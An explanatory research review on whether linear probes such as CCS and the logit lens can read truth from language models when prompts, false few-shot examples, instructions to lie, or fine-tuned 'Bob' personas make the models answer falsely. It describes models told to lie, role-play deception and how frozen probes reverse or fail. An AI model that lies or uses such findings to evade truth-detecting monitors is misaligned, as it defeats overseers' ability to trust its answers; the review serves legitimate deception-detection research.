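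Choosing the sign on misled questions inflates the score of a probe that only copies the model's answers. For UnifiedQA, it would raise that score on the misleading prompt from 27% to 73%, so the probe would seem to lose only 12 points while the model's outputs lost 58.

Nandi and colleagues write that they chose the sign that gave the higher accuracy on "the test set", which could mean the ordinary test set or the misleading one. Their results for DeBERTa suggest they meant the ordinary one. When the prompt named the wrong answer first, every method, including CCS, scored below 31% on DeBERTa. If they had chosen the sign on those same questions, CCS would have scored at least 50% on every dataset, so its average would also have been at least 50%.

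The random probes support this inference. A random direction is as likely as its opposite, so random probes should average 50% if no one chooses their signs. They averaged below 31%, so their signs must have been chosen, probably using the ordinary prompts. If the researchers chose the sign for UnifiedQA the same way, its 80% was not inflated by a favourable choice of sign. Even with a favourable choice, a probe that copied the outputs could not have exceeded 73%.

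Fixing the sign still takes labels from a context where the researcher knows the right answers. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025), a reimplementation of the method, uses Platt scaling to avoid the sign ambiguity. Platt scaling learns a scale and an offset for the probe's scores, and a negative scale reverses them. It normally uses labelled examples, so the context those examples come from still matters.

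### When the prompt names the wrong answer

The DeBERTa result is also the clearest failure in the experiment. Even the supervised probe, fitted with labels on ordinary prompts, was wrong more than two-thirds of the time. There is a simpler explanation for this than the prompt having reversed the model's representation of truth.

The answer named in this prompt is always false, so a probe that responds even partly to repetition will be pushed toward the false answer. Suppose a probe's score rises by 1 when a candidate answer is true and by 2 when the prompt has already named that answer. On ordinary prompts, the true answer scores 1 and the false one 0. When the prompt names the wrong answer, the false answer scores 2, so the probe picks it every time, even though truth still adds 1 to the score. The experiment does not show whether this happened in DeBERTa, but it would explain why even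 random probes failed.

Centring would not remove this effect, because the named answer changes from question to question. Refitting a supervised probe would not settle whether truth was still readable either, because the probe could score perfectly by learning to choose whichever answer the prompt had not named. A fairer test would name the right answer for half of the questions and the wrong one for the rest, so that being named in the prompt would not indicate whether an answer was true.

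The failure matters more than its cause to someone who wants to detect false answers. A single sentence, with no instruction to answer falsely, made both the outputs and the frozen probes mostly wrong. Across the models, the probes generally lost accuracy when the outputs did, but they lost less, and CCS kept its accuracy best in T5 and UnifiedQA. Since UnifiedQA is a retrained T5, the good results again come mainly from one family of models.

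### What an untrained probe can score

Earlier in 2023, Fabien Roger's *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* had measured how well random probes can do. Roger studied UnifiedQA and GPT-J on datasets where a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy, and repeated each experiment with ten random starts.

Roger created the random probes by taking the starting weights that CCS uses and skipping the fitting. These probes averaged 75% on some of the easy datasets. Part of that score comes from using the test labels to choose each probe's sign.

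The choice of sign cannot explain all of this accuracy, because a direction unrelated to truth would score about 50% with either sign. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a direction reaches 75% accuracy when truth shifts the score by about two-thirds of the standard deviation due to everything else. Random directions would rarely produce a shift that large unless truth were one of the larger differences between the activations.

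Burns, the first author of the original CCS paper, replied to Roger in the comments and took the result as further evidence that truth is prominent. Burns expected the result to hold mainly for UnifiedQA and the easiest datasets, and recalled that random probes had scored close to chance in an earlier check of one narrow setting. Roger wrote that CCS beat random probes, but "not by a huge margin". Burns objected that raising accuracy from 75% to 95% cuts the number of errors to a fifth.

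Both descriptions are accurate, but the error rate is the more useful measure when the goal is to detect false answers. Burns agreed that future work should compare probes with random probes rather than with guessing, and Canavan and colleagues later did so on Llama 3.1 models.

The random-probe baseline weakens the first test more than the later one. With the absurd prefix, UnifiedQA's output accuracy was 70.9%, so a random probe scoring 75% would have beaten the outputs without any fitting. The comparison is loose because Roger's 75% comes from easy datasets and ordinary prompts, while the 70.9% averages all ten datasets. Still, CCS's 12.9-point lead over the misled outputs does not measure how much the method contributed.

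### Twenty directions that work equally well

Roger also showed that the direction CCS finds is far from unique. After fitting one probe, Roger fitted a second with its direction at right angles to the first, a third at right angles to both, and so on up to twenty. Accuracy fell only slightly. For a UnifiedQA probe fitted to all the datasets together, removing the first direction lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%.

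Roger concluded that there are many truth-like features and that it may be hard to tell which one corresponds to what the model believes. Burns doubted that the directions differed in any way that mattered. If true and false statements form two well-separated clusters, many lines will separate them, and these lines may all classify new statements the same way. As an extreme example, suppose an activation vector has 1,024 numbers, and every one is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. There are then 1,024 directions at right angles to one another that each classify every statement correctly, and they all carry the same information.

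Another of Roger's experiments doesn't show whether there is one truth-like feature or several. Roger calculated the average activation for true statements and for false ones, and removed the direction running from one to the other. Both CCS and supervised probes then fell to about 50% accuracy. Burns took this to suggest that there was, in effect, only one truth-like feature. But another commenter constructed artificial data with two separate features that each predicted the label, and removing the same kind of direction left no useful linear classifier there either.

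The question matters for robustness because directions that agree on ordinary prompts may disagree on misleading ones. UnifiedQA's answers were right 85% of the time on ordinary prompts, so a direction that followed its answers would have looked similar to one that followed the truth. On the prompt asking for the incorrect answer, a direction that followed the model's answers would score 27%, while one that followed the truth would stay accurate. Running all twenty probes on that prompt would show whether Burns was right, but neither Roger nor Nandi and colleagues did so.

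Roger ran CCS from ten random starts and got similar directions each time, at least on datasets where it was accurate, so the direction it finds there is not arbitrary. Roger also found that one probe fitted to all the datasets was about as accurate as separate probes for each. The single probe had therefore found something the datasets share, which might be truth or something that normally accompanies it.

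On other data, truth is not the most prominent property. Canavan and colleagues tested political statements with prompts that asked whether they were factually correct. The predictions of CCS and the ordinary principal-component probe agreed more with the statements' political leaning than with their accuracy. Only combinations of several principal-component probes avoided this. Burns's explanation may well hold for film reviews and simple questions, but we cannot assume it holds for the statements we would most like to check.

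### A change to the last few words

CCS reads the activation at the last token, which in the original experiments was normally the answer. Roger tested whether CCS still worked when other text followed the answer, such as a full stop, "That's right!" or "Mark for this question:".

None of the additions to the prompt affected CCS on UnifiedQA's encoder. On GPT-J's last layer, the full stop made no difference, but the confirmation and the request made CCS much less accurate. A supervised probe on the same layer was unaffected, so the truth could still be read from that layer even though CCS no longer found it. Eight layers earlier, the added text reduced CCS's accuracy less.

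Roger speculates that GPT-J's last layer mostly contains what the model needs to predict the next token. After "Yes", that may depend on whether "Yes" was right, while after "Mark for this question:" the model has to predict a mark. UnifiedQA's encoder passes its last layer to the decoder instead, so that layer may hold more general information. Burns thought this resembled the original paper's finding that earlier layers held up better under a misleading prompt.

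These additions disrupted CCS even though they did not push GPT-J towards false answers. A drop in a probe's accuracy under a misleading prompt may therefore come from the prompt's wording rather than from a change in how the model represents truth. A fair experiment would include a control prompt of similar length and position that leaves the model's answers correct.

The dependence on the last token also casts doubt on the published GPT-J figures. *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS* lists major bugs that Roger reported in both released versions of the code. The GitHub version left out the sigmoid function, so its probes did not produce probabilities. Burns and colleagues ran their experiments with the other version, which wrongly added a space and an end-of-text marker to GPT-J's inputs. If the published figures include this error, the probe read GPT-J's activations at the marker rather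 than at the answer, which may be one reason its accuracy was so low. The error does not affect UnifiedQA.

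## False few-shot examples and the layer where the wrong answer appears

Neither the absurd prefix nor the sentences that Nandi and colleagues added made GPT-J's answers clearly worse. *Overthinking the Truth*, by Danny Halawi, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Jacob Steinhardt, describes a prompt that does. The prompt gives the model up to 40 worked examples of a task (few-shot examples), all with wrong labels, followed by a new item to label.

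The wrong labels follow a rule. If the task is to sort news articles, a prompt might label every world article "Sports", every sports article "Business", and so on. The researchers tested 11 models on 14 classification datasets, with 1,000 prompts for each model and dataset. They drew a new rule for each prompt. The models were GPT-J, GPT2-XL, GPT-NeoX, an instruction-tuned version of each, four sizes of Pythia, and Llama 2 7B.

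GPT-J was right 65.5% of the time after true examples and 37.4% after false ones. Nine of the datasets have more than two labels, so the researchers could check whether the false examples had misled the model or only confused it. After 40 false examples, GPT-J chose the label prescribed by the rule behind those examples about twice as often as with no examples, so it was following the rule at least in part. Random labels, which follow no rule, lowered its accuracy by 15 points, about half as much as the false ones did, so some of the loss may be confusion.

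### Reading an answer from a middle layer

The researchers did not use CCS. They used the logit lens, which decodes an answer from a middle layer in the same way that the model decodes one from its last layer. Each layer adds something to the vector it receives and passes on the sum, so a middle layer's vector is like an unfinished version of the last one. The model normally rescales the last vector and multiplies it by a matrix W, which has one row of weights for each possible token. This gives every token a score, called a logit. The logit lens does the same to the vector h at layer ℓ:

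scores at layer ℓ = W · LayerNorm(h_ℓ)

LayerNorm is the rescaling step. If "positive" scores higher than "negative", the lens's answer is "positive". Comparing the two scores measures the vector along one direction, much as a linear probe does, but the weights come from the model rather than from fitting.

Like CCS, the lens needs no truth labels to produce its scores. It shows which answer the model would give if it stopped at a given layer, and it has no sign ambiguity because each score belongs to an actual word. Unlike CCS, it uses no contrast pairs and does not search for anything with the logical properties of truth. It also reads the token just before the answer, while CCS reads the end of a text that already contains a candidate answer.

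Halawi and colleagues argue that high accuracy means more for the lens than for a supervised probe, because the lens reads a direction that the model uses for its output. Low accuracy is less informative, since the information may lie along another direction. In some models the lens hardly works. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in BLOOM, the lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half of the layers. Their tuned lens first adjusts each layer's vector with a learned linear map. They trained the map on ordinary text to reproduce the model's final output, so it needs no truth labels either.

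### The critical layer

In the early layers, the lens is about equally accurate after true and false examples. At some depth, accuracy keeps rising after true examples but falls after false ones. The researchers call this depth the critical layer and define it as the layer where the gap in accuracy first reaches half its final size. In GPT-J, it comes between layers 13 and 14 of 28 on all but two datasets. In Llama 2 7B, it comes between layers 13 and 17.

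Belrose and colleagues, who included Halawi and Steinhardt, used the tuned lens and found a similar pattern in BLOOM and two GPT-Neo models. On a dataset of sentence pairs, accuracy after false examples peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last layer.

If false examples lower accuracy through the late layers, removing those layers should restore some of the lost accuracy. Halawi and colleagues removed the layers after layer 16 in GPT-J, layer 30 in GPT2-XL and layer 32 in GPT-NeoX. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

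| Model | Full model, true examples | Full model, false examples | Late layers cut, true examples | Late layers cut, false examples | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 65.5 | 37.4 | 64.0 | 47.7 | 37% |
| GPT2-XL | 54.2 | 42.0 | 53.7 | 44.6 | 22% |
| GPT-NeoX | 61.7 | 45.2 | 62.2 | 46.1 | 5% |

The last column divides the gain after false examples by the full model's gap between true and false examples. For GPT-J this is

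(47.7 − 37.4) / (65.5 − 37.4) ≈ 37%

On average, cutting the late layers raised accuracy by 10.3 points for GPT-J but only 0.9 points for GPT-NeoX, the largest of the three models. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so GPT-J's gain is real, but GPT-NeoX's could be noise.

Even in GPT-J, a gap of 16 points remained after the cut. The false examples had already caused more than half of the loss in accuracy by layer 16, so the answer at that layer is not simply the one the model would have given without them. The pattern also depends on the wording of the prompt. With false examples, accuracy rose and then fell with depth for ten of 15 wordings of a film-review task, but not for four others. The last wording gave poor results even with true examples.

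### Heads that copy false labels

Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. In GPT-J, removing only the late attention heads raised accuracy after false examples to 47.6%, about the same as removing the late layers entirely. Removing only the late MLPs raised it to just 38.0%. In GPT-NeoX, removing the late attention heads did not help.

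Halawi and colleagues suspected that the false answers came from attention heads that look back at the labels of similar examples and copy them. They searched for these heads with a toy task in which the model labels objects as plants, sports or animals. If the examples label tomato, garlic and kale as "sport" and the new object is a beet, such a head would attend mostly to the labels that followed the other vegetables and make "sport" more likely.

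They scored each head by its attention to the labels of examples in the same class as the input, minus its average attention per class to the labels of the other classes. Suppose the input is a vegetable and there are two other classes. A head that puts 0.6 of its attention on the labels of the vegetable examples and 0.2 on those of the other two classes combined scores 0.6 − 0.2/2 = 0.5. A head that puts 0.3 on each class scores 0.3 − 0.6/2 = 0. The scores were low in the early layers and rose around the critical layer.

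The researchers call the high-scoring heads false induction heads, after induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the last time. Removing the top five from GPT-J, about 1% of its heads, closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between true and false examples, averaged over the 14 datasets. It lowered accuracy after true examples by only about 1.3 points. Removing five random heads barely helped. The researchers chose which heads to remove using only the toy task, so these heads evidently play a role in other tasks too. When only half of the examples had wrong labels, removing the same heads closed just 15% of the gap.

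Such heads also help models learn new rules from examples. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave models sums whose answers were all too high by one, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5. After 16 examples, Gemma-2 9B followed the pattern on 86% of new sums. When the researchers replaced the output of six heads with what those heads produce after ordinary sums, the model gave the ordinary answer every time.

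The same six heads contributed to a letter-shifting cipher and to addition in base 8, where 13+35=50 is correct. Ye and colleagues found similar groups of heads in two Llama models and a Mistral model. They warn that removing false induction heads to make a model more truthful could damage useful abilities.

### A falsehood or a new convention?

This overlap points to the main difficulty in interpreting the experiment. If a prompt labels every favourable review "negative" and every unfavourable one "positive", a reader could conclude either that the writer makes mistakes or that the two words have swapped meanings for this task. Under the second reading, "negative" is the correct label for a favourable review. *Overthinking the Truth* counts that answer as an error. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) counted such answers as successes in a similar test with swapped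 labels, because it was measuring how well models learn new associations.

Halawi and colleagues tested the relabelling explanation by replacing "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in a film-review task. If the meaning of the labels made no difference, the lens should have given the same results. Accuracy still fell in the late layers, but it no longer rose above chance in the early layers. They conclude that it matters whether the labels are true.

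The test shows that the early layers favour the answer that fits the ordinary meaning of the words, but not that the late layers produce something the model treats as false. "A" has no true meaning for a film review, so accuracy can fall in the late layers when the model is only learning a convention. Ye and colleagues describe the original task as two steps, classifying the text and then changing the label. On that account, the middle layers hold the classification, and the final answer is a translation of it.

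Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, measured the two influences separately. They gave Qwen3-4B twelve examples with ordinary labels, such as "animal" and "food", or with the same labels swapped. They then measured by how much the log-probability of the label that the examples called for exceeded that of the other label. The margin was 5.40 with ordinary labels and 0.35 with swapped ones. If the examples contribute R to the margin and the meaning of the words contributes P, then

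R + P = 5.40 and R − P = 0.35

so R is about 2.9 and P about 2.5. With swapped labels, the two influences nearly cancelled out, and the prescribed label was only about 1.4 times as probable as the true one. In the 8-billion-parameter version, R was 3.9 and P 2.9, so the larger model followed the examples more readily.

The heads that carried R were the same kind as those that copied made-up labels such as "foo" and "bar", for which no answer is false. So a false induction head may be an ordinary label-copying head in a prompt with swapped labels. This makes the relabelling explanation more plausible, though it doesn't prove that the models in the 2023 experiment treated the labels as a convention.

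### Which layer should a probe read?

A linear readout of GPT-J's activations performs very differently before and after the critical layer. How well a probe withstands a misleading context therefore depends on the layer it reads, which is consistent with the difference between UnifiedQA's encoder and decoder in the first test. This doesn't establish whether CCS would succeed at GPT-J's layer 13. High accuracy with the lens implies that a supervised probe could do well at the same layer and token, but an unsupervised probe like CCS might find something more prominent than the answer.

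In each model, the critical layer was nearly the same across datasets, so someone could in principle locate it on tasks with known answers and then probe earlier layers on other tasks.

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reports a similar late change in a newer model, Llama-3.2-1B, using eight examples that all had the same label. When the examples all said "cat" and the new item described a dog, the logit lens gave "dog" almost every time at layers 9 to 11 of 16 and never by layer 14. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Liu scored only descriptions of dogs. A middle layer biased towards the word "dog" whatever the description would also score near 100%, and Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens is biased towards some words over others. Even with balanced examples, accuracy fell from nearly 100% in the middle layers to 49%. In a second model, Pythia-1B, zeroing the heads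 that most strongly promoted the repeated label did not restore the right answer.

Other tasks show the opposite pattern. *Wrong Before Right* (2026) used 278 pairs of contexts that differ only in a detail, such as a negation, that reverses the right answer. The middle layers leaned towards the wrong answer, and the late layers corrected it. On such questions, a reading from the middle layers would make a truthful model look mistaken.

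A well-chosen layer may also stop working as a conversation goes on. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that statements that started on the non-factual side of a direction could move to the factual side within a few turns. This mainly affected statements relevant to the conversation, while generic facts generally stayed in place. A frozen probe checked only on generic facts could therefore seem reliable while giving reversed readings on the topic being discussed.

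## Chat models told to lie

When a prompt contains false examples, a model may only be learning to use the labels differently. A direct order to lie makes this explanation less plausible. In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) gave such orders to LLaMA-2-70b-chat, a model trained to hold conversations and follow instructions. One prompt called it a "lying, and deceitful artificial intelligence" and told it to give the opposite of the correct answer, even if it secretly knew that answer.

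The main experiments on chat models told to lie use supervised probes, so they test whether truth can still be decoded from the model's activations and whether a direction fitted in an honest context still tracks truth. They don't test whether an unsupervised probe would find that direction.

### Do models obey?

Campbell and colleagues asked the model whether simple statements were true or false. They kept only statements that a smaller model had classified correctly with high confidence, so that a wrong answer was unlikely to come from missing knowledge. On scientific facts, the model was right 96% of the time when prompted to answer honestly and 4% when prompted to lie.

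To get lies this consistent, the researchers had to write the start of the model's reply, for example "The statement is definitely". Without this opening, the model told to lie tended to start its reply with "False" but to put filler words before "True", which distorted the comparison between the two words.

They also prompted the model to output "True" for false statements and "False" for true ones. The model mostly didn't follow this instruction, and its accuracy on scientific facts stayed at 81% or higher. Since it did lie when told to lie, it probably didn't treat that order as just a rule to swap the two words.

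In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told seven models either to be truthful or to be deceptive and assess each statement incorrectly. The table gives output accuracy in percent under the truthful instruction, then under the deceptive one.

| Model | Simple statements | Statements with "not" | Varied claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97 → 10 | 93 → 32 | 77 → 30 |
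| Llama 3.1 70B | 99 → 60 | 97 → 69 | 78 → 36 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 95 → 49 | 86 → 57 | 73 → 50 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98 → 16 | 95 → 44 | 79 → 43 |
| Mistral 7B | 96 → 92 | 89 → 61 | 77 → 63 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 97 → 79 | 93 → 86 | 78 → 61 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 94 → 60 | 90 → 69 | 78 → 55 |

On simple statements, only Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B readily followed deceptive instructions, although Long and colleagues write that all these models do. Mistral hardly changed its answers, and the larger Llama followed the instructions less than the smaller one. Gemma 2 2B scored within about a point of 50% on six of the seven kinds of statement, as we would expect from a model that gives the same answer to everything. The researchers ran their probes on the two models that followed the instructions best.

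### A reading that reverses after layer 23

LLaMA-2-70b-chat has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each. Campbell and colleagues trained a supervised probe on each head to predict whether the statement was true. Each probe's input was the head's output at the last token before the answer, a vector of 128 numbers. They then tested the probes trained under the honest prompt on the lying prompt without refitting them, and vice versa.

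In the early and middle layers, a fair number of probes transferred well, with accuracies up to about 90%. From about layer 23, many did very badly, with accuracies as low as 10%. Both figures are extremes among more than 5,000 heads.

A probe with 10% accuracy still separates true statements from false ones, but its reading is reversed. It gives low scores to most true statements and high scores to most false ones. A probe with no information about truth would be right about half the time. Accuracy would also be about half if the lying prompt had pushed all the scores so far in one direction that the probe called every statement true or every statement false.

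The researchers also compared the weights of probes fitted separately under the two prompts. In the early and middle layers, many pairs of probes pointed in similar directions. In later layers, they pointed in opposite directions, as we would expect if the reading had reversed.

The late probes may have detected the model's coming answer rather than truth. Under an honest prompt, the model is about to call true statements "True", so the labels cannot separate the two. A probe that followed the coming answer would show the same reversal when the model is told to lie. Campbell and colleagues leave open whether the reversed signal represents truth, the intention to lie or the answer word.

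They found that the attention layers before layer 40 contributed little directly to the choice between "True" and "False", while layers 45 to 75 contributed most. The reversal around layer 23 therefore comes well before the model writes its answer into the activations it uses to predict the next word, but it may still reflect a decision about what to answer.

To find out which layers matter for lying, the researchers copied the outputs of attention heads from an honest run into a lying one. Copying the outputs from layers 19 to 23 at the last 25 tokens raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. Copying the outputs of only 46 selected heads in these layers raised it to 83%. The researchers selected these heads using 50 statements and one pair of prompts, but they also worked with several other prompts and topics.

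Copying the 46 heads' activations from the honest run at the last token alone raised accuracy only from 4% to 9%. Much of the relevant computation evidently happens before the token that the probes read. The experiment doesn't show that the lying model still represented the truth, since the copied activations may have supplied the honest run's answer.

### Decoding the answer or the truth

Long and colleagues refitted their probes under each instruction, again at the last token before the answer. The probes predicted the answer the instruction called for, which under the deceptive instruction is the opposite of the truth. In Llama 3.1 8B, the better of their two supervised probe types peaked at 84% accuracy under the truthful instruction and 80% under the deceptive one, both near the middle of the network. Long and colleagues conclude that the model's factual signal is preserved and that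 later layers only change which word the model selects.

The probe accuracies support the first half of this conclusion only in a weak sense. With its sign reversed, the deceptive-context probe would predict the truth with 80% accuracy. But when told to lie, Llama 3.1 8B judged about 10% of simple statements correctly, so reversing the model's own answers, as with UnifiedQA, would give about 90% accuracy without a probe.

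To show that the model keeps track of the truth separately from its false answer, one would have to tell apart two kinds of direction:

| Context | Statement | Score along a truth direction | Score along an answer direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | True | High | High |
| Honest | False | Low | Low |
| Told to lie | True | High | Low |
| Told to lie | False | Low | High |

A probe refitted in the lying context can use either direction, because its sign is fitted to the labels. A frozen probe would distinguish the two directions. *The Truth Was Never Gone* later compared frozen and refitted probes in a model rewarded for deceiving.

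Long and colleagues argue that the factual signal must be preserved because a single boundary in the activations predicts the prescribed answer under all three of their instructions (the third was neutral). Separately fitted probes do not establish that such a boundary exists. If it did, it would correspond to the answer direction in the table, along which true and false statements switch sides when the model is told to lie. That would be evidence that truth cannot be read consistently, at least along that direction. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) also describes these probes as tracking the instructed output rather than the truth.

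Long and colleagues looked for the layers where deceptive instructions change the activations most. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that represent an activation vector using a few of many thousands of features. At each layer, they averaged the features over all statements for each instruction, then compared the averages. In Llama 3.1 8B, the truthful and deceptive averages moved apart most sharply between about layers 10 and 16, while the truthful and neutral averages stayed close throughout.

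These shifts show where the instruction has an effect, but not whether it reverses the representation of truth. Suppose a true statement adds 1 to some feature and a false one subtracts 1. With equal numbers of each, the average is zero, and it stays zero if the instruction to lie swaps the two. The averages mostly capture what statements under the same instruction have in common, which CCS would remove by centring.

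### The labels choose the direction

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* includes an experiment closer to the design of CCS. The researchers appended both "Yes" and "No" to each question and read the activation at the answer. They told Gemma 3 27B that it was "opposite day" and that it should reverse its answers, then gave it two examples of reversed answers. The model's output accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%.

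A frozen supervised probe, trained without this prompt, separated true from false answers much less well after the instruction. After the examples, it ranked false answers above true ones. A second model, Qwen3 14B, showed the same pattern. So a probe's output can reverse even when the probe is applied to a candidate answer, as in CCS, rather than to the token before the answer.

The researchers then fitted a probe to questions from both contexts, labelling the factually correct answers as true in each, and found a direction that still tracked the facts on opposite day. The truth could therefore still be read from the model, but the original probe's direction matched it only in the honest context.

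Ying and colleagues labelled their data the opposite way. They gave Llama 3.3 70B true and false statements after the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", and counted the true statements as lies because the prompt asks for falsehoods. Supervised probes fitted to ordinary facts had an AUROC of about 0.55 on these labels, or about 0.45 against the literal truth, so they predicted neither the truth nor the prescribed answer to any useful degree.

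Ying and colleagues fitted one probe to all their kinds of data together, and it did well on each. They call its direction a general truth direction, but when the prompt asks for falsehoods, their labels count a preference for false statements as correct. In that context, the probe tracks the answer the prompt asks for rather than the truth. They also supplied the statements themselves, so this experiment did not test whether the model would lie.

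With suitable labels, researchers can fit a probe to track either the facts or the answer the model was instructed to give. With an unsupervised probe, they have no labels to determine which of the two it finds.

### Other contexts that move truth directions

Context other than an order to lie can also change how a model represents truth. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) studied how passages of evidence, such as fact-checks and film synopses, affect four models. They had each model support and refute the same statement, and subtracted the activations for the false response from those for the true one. They did this with and without the passage, then measured the angle between the two resulting vectors.

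The two vectors were almost at right angles in the early layers and most similar in the middle ones, around layer 15 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. In later layers, the angle either levelled off or grew again. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training changed the direction more than passages that agreed with it.

Such a change matters for a frozen probe. If the difference between true and false has length d and turns by an angle θ, the part that still lies along the old direction is

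d · cos θ

At 60 degrees, half of the difference remains. At 90 degrees, nothing remains, and beyond that the reading reverses.

However, the angle may not be specific to truth. Swapping a statement's "true" and "false" labels reverses both of its vectors and leaves the angle between them unchanged. A change in the angle could therefore reflect a change in how the model represents truth or in how it represents supporting or refuting a statement.

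*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested CCS and supervised probes on Llama 2 and OLMo models, with other sentences placed before the statement being judged. The probes generally responded to relevant sentences, as they should, but often also to irrelevant ones. A change in a probe's reading is therefore not by itself a sign of deception.

### How unsupervised probes might fare

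No published study appears to have tested CCS or a principal-component probe on a chat model explicitly ordered to lie. Nandi and colleagues ran a similar test, asking older models for the incorrect answer. Two experiments on chat models are similar in other ways.

In a further part of the work on Gemma 3 27B, the researchers ran CCS 100 times and kept the 70 probes that were at least 90% accurate on general questions with no preceding conversation. They then applied these probes, without retraining them, after long role-play conversations in which the model's side of the dialogue made claims about its own consciousness or the spiritual power of chakras. Many of the probes scored below chance, even on the general questions.

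The model still answered 95% of the general questions correctly after either conversation, so false answers cannot explain the failure. The supervised probe, which the researchers had also fitted to opposite-day prompts, stayed fairly stable on these questions. The researchers report no CCS results for opposite day itself.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) report more encouraging evidence in *Truth is Universal*. They used 26 role-play scenarios in which LLaMA3-8B-Instruct had a reason to lie but was not told to. In one, it played an estate agent who needed to sell a house with hidden termites. Each scenario also had a version with no reason to lie. They fitted probes to plain factual statements and their negations, then applied the probes to 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies.

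CCS classified 73% of the replies correctly, with a standard deviation of 12 points between runs on different samples of the training data. An ordinary supervised probe reached 79%, and a supervised method designed to separate truth from the effect of negation reached 95%. A direction that marked truth in plain statements also marked it in most lies, so the readings did not reverse, though CCS found such a direction only imperfectly. All these probes used layer 12 of 32. This fits the finding that probes transfer best before the later layers, although Campbell and colleagues used a different model and probed a different token.

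Instructed lies may also differ internally from spontaneous ones. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) compared the two using supervised probes that separate honest from deceptive behaviour. A probe fitted on instructed deception scored 1.000 on instructed deceptive and honest responses and 0.893 on spontaneous ones. But at the last token of the prompt, before the model replied, the directions for the two kinds of deception were almost at right angles. Campbell and colleagues and Long and colleagues also took their readings just before the answer, so their results may carry over poorly to a model that lies without being told to.

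## Models trained to answer falsely for one named character

Telling a model to lie tests a probe only if the model obeys, and several of the chat models obeyed poorly. Mallen and colleagues got false answers more reliably by fine-tuning models, which means training them further on new examples. Their "quirky" models, mentioned earlier, answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and make systematic errors when it names Bob. Alice's prompts are the honest contexts and Bob's are the misled ones, and every question appears in both.

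The researchers built 12 datasets on subjects including arithmetic, capital cities, populations, film and product sentiment, and school science. They fitted both supervised and unsupervised probes, including CCS and the principal-component probe. This makes the study a much more direct test of the original claim than the experiments on chat models.

### An error in the first digit

In the addition dataset, the model judges whether a sum is correct. Alice adds correctly, while Bob raises the first digit of the result by one. For 23 + 45, Alice's answer is 68 and Bob's is 78, so they judge statements about the sum as follows:

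| Statement | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 23 + 45 = 68 | True | False |
| 23 + 45 = 78 | False | True |
| 23 + 45 = 61 | False | False |

Bob's errors in the other datasets also follow rules that a person might plausibly use, and some of his answers are still correct. *Quirky Models and Datasets*, the released collection, includes a question about whether the town of Leiria has more than 30,000 inhabitants. The correct answer is yes, and the model learns to answer yes for Alice and no for Bob. When the same question is about Richmond, it learns to answer yes for both.

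The third row of the table makes this a better test than plain negation. If Bob contradicted the truth every time, anyone could recover the truth by reversing his answers, as with UnifiedQA when the prompt asked for the incorrect answer. With the adding error, reversing Bob's answers gives the wrong result in the third row, and copying them gives the wrong result in the other two. A probe that gets all three rows right must use information that Bob's answer does not contain.

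Plausible errors also weaken the relabelling explanation that complicated the few-shot experiments, because swapping the meanings of "True" and "False" would not produce Bob's column. But the addition dataset may make probing easier in another way. Bob's rule starts from the correct sum, so a model that follows it probably computes 68 on the way to 78. A model that reached Bob's answer by a shortcut would be less likely to compute the correct sum.

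### Performance gap recovered

Mallen and colleagues rated the difficulty of each question. In their most demanding test, they fitted a probe on Alice's easy questions and applied it unchanged to Bob's hard ones. This imitates a situation in which people can check a model's answers only on easy questions but want the truth about hard ones, where they do not trust the model.

A raw AUROC would be difficult to interpret here, since the models do not know all the hard answers even when they answer for Alice. The researchers therefore report the performance gap recovered:

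(probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

As before, the floor is a probe fitted to Bob's answers and the ceiling one fitted to the truth in Alice's contexts. With a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, the gap is 0.34. The best supervised probe, a logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 75% of it on Bob's hard questions, which corresponds to an AUROC of

0.53 + 0.75 × 0.34 ≈ 0.79

When the test questions were no harder than those used for fitting, it recovered 89%.

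The scale has an awkward feature at the bottom. The floor is slightly above 0.5 because Bob is sometimes right, so a probe that knows nothing would score

(0.50 − 0.53) / 0.34 ≈ −9%

while one that copies Bob would score 0%. A result close to zero therefore doesn't reveal whether a probe has found Bob's answers or hardly anything.

### Honest contexts or all contexts

The table compares probes fitted on different data, all tested on Bob's hard questions. The AUROCs are approximate because they are conversions from the average floor and ceiling.

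| Probe | Fitted on | Gap recovered | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best supervised probe | Alice's easy questions | 75% | 0.79 |
| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 54% | 0.71 |
| Principal-component probe | Alice's easy questions | 54% | 0.71 |
| Principal-component probe | All data | 36% | 0.65 |
| CCS | All data | 15% | 0.58 |

The 54% is a success because a frozen probe, whose direction was found without truth labels, transferred to harder questions that the model answered using a false rule. The probe closed more than half of the gap between Bob's answers and the best available reading of the truth.

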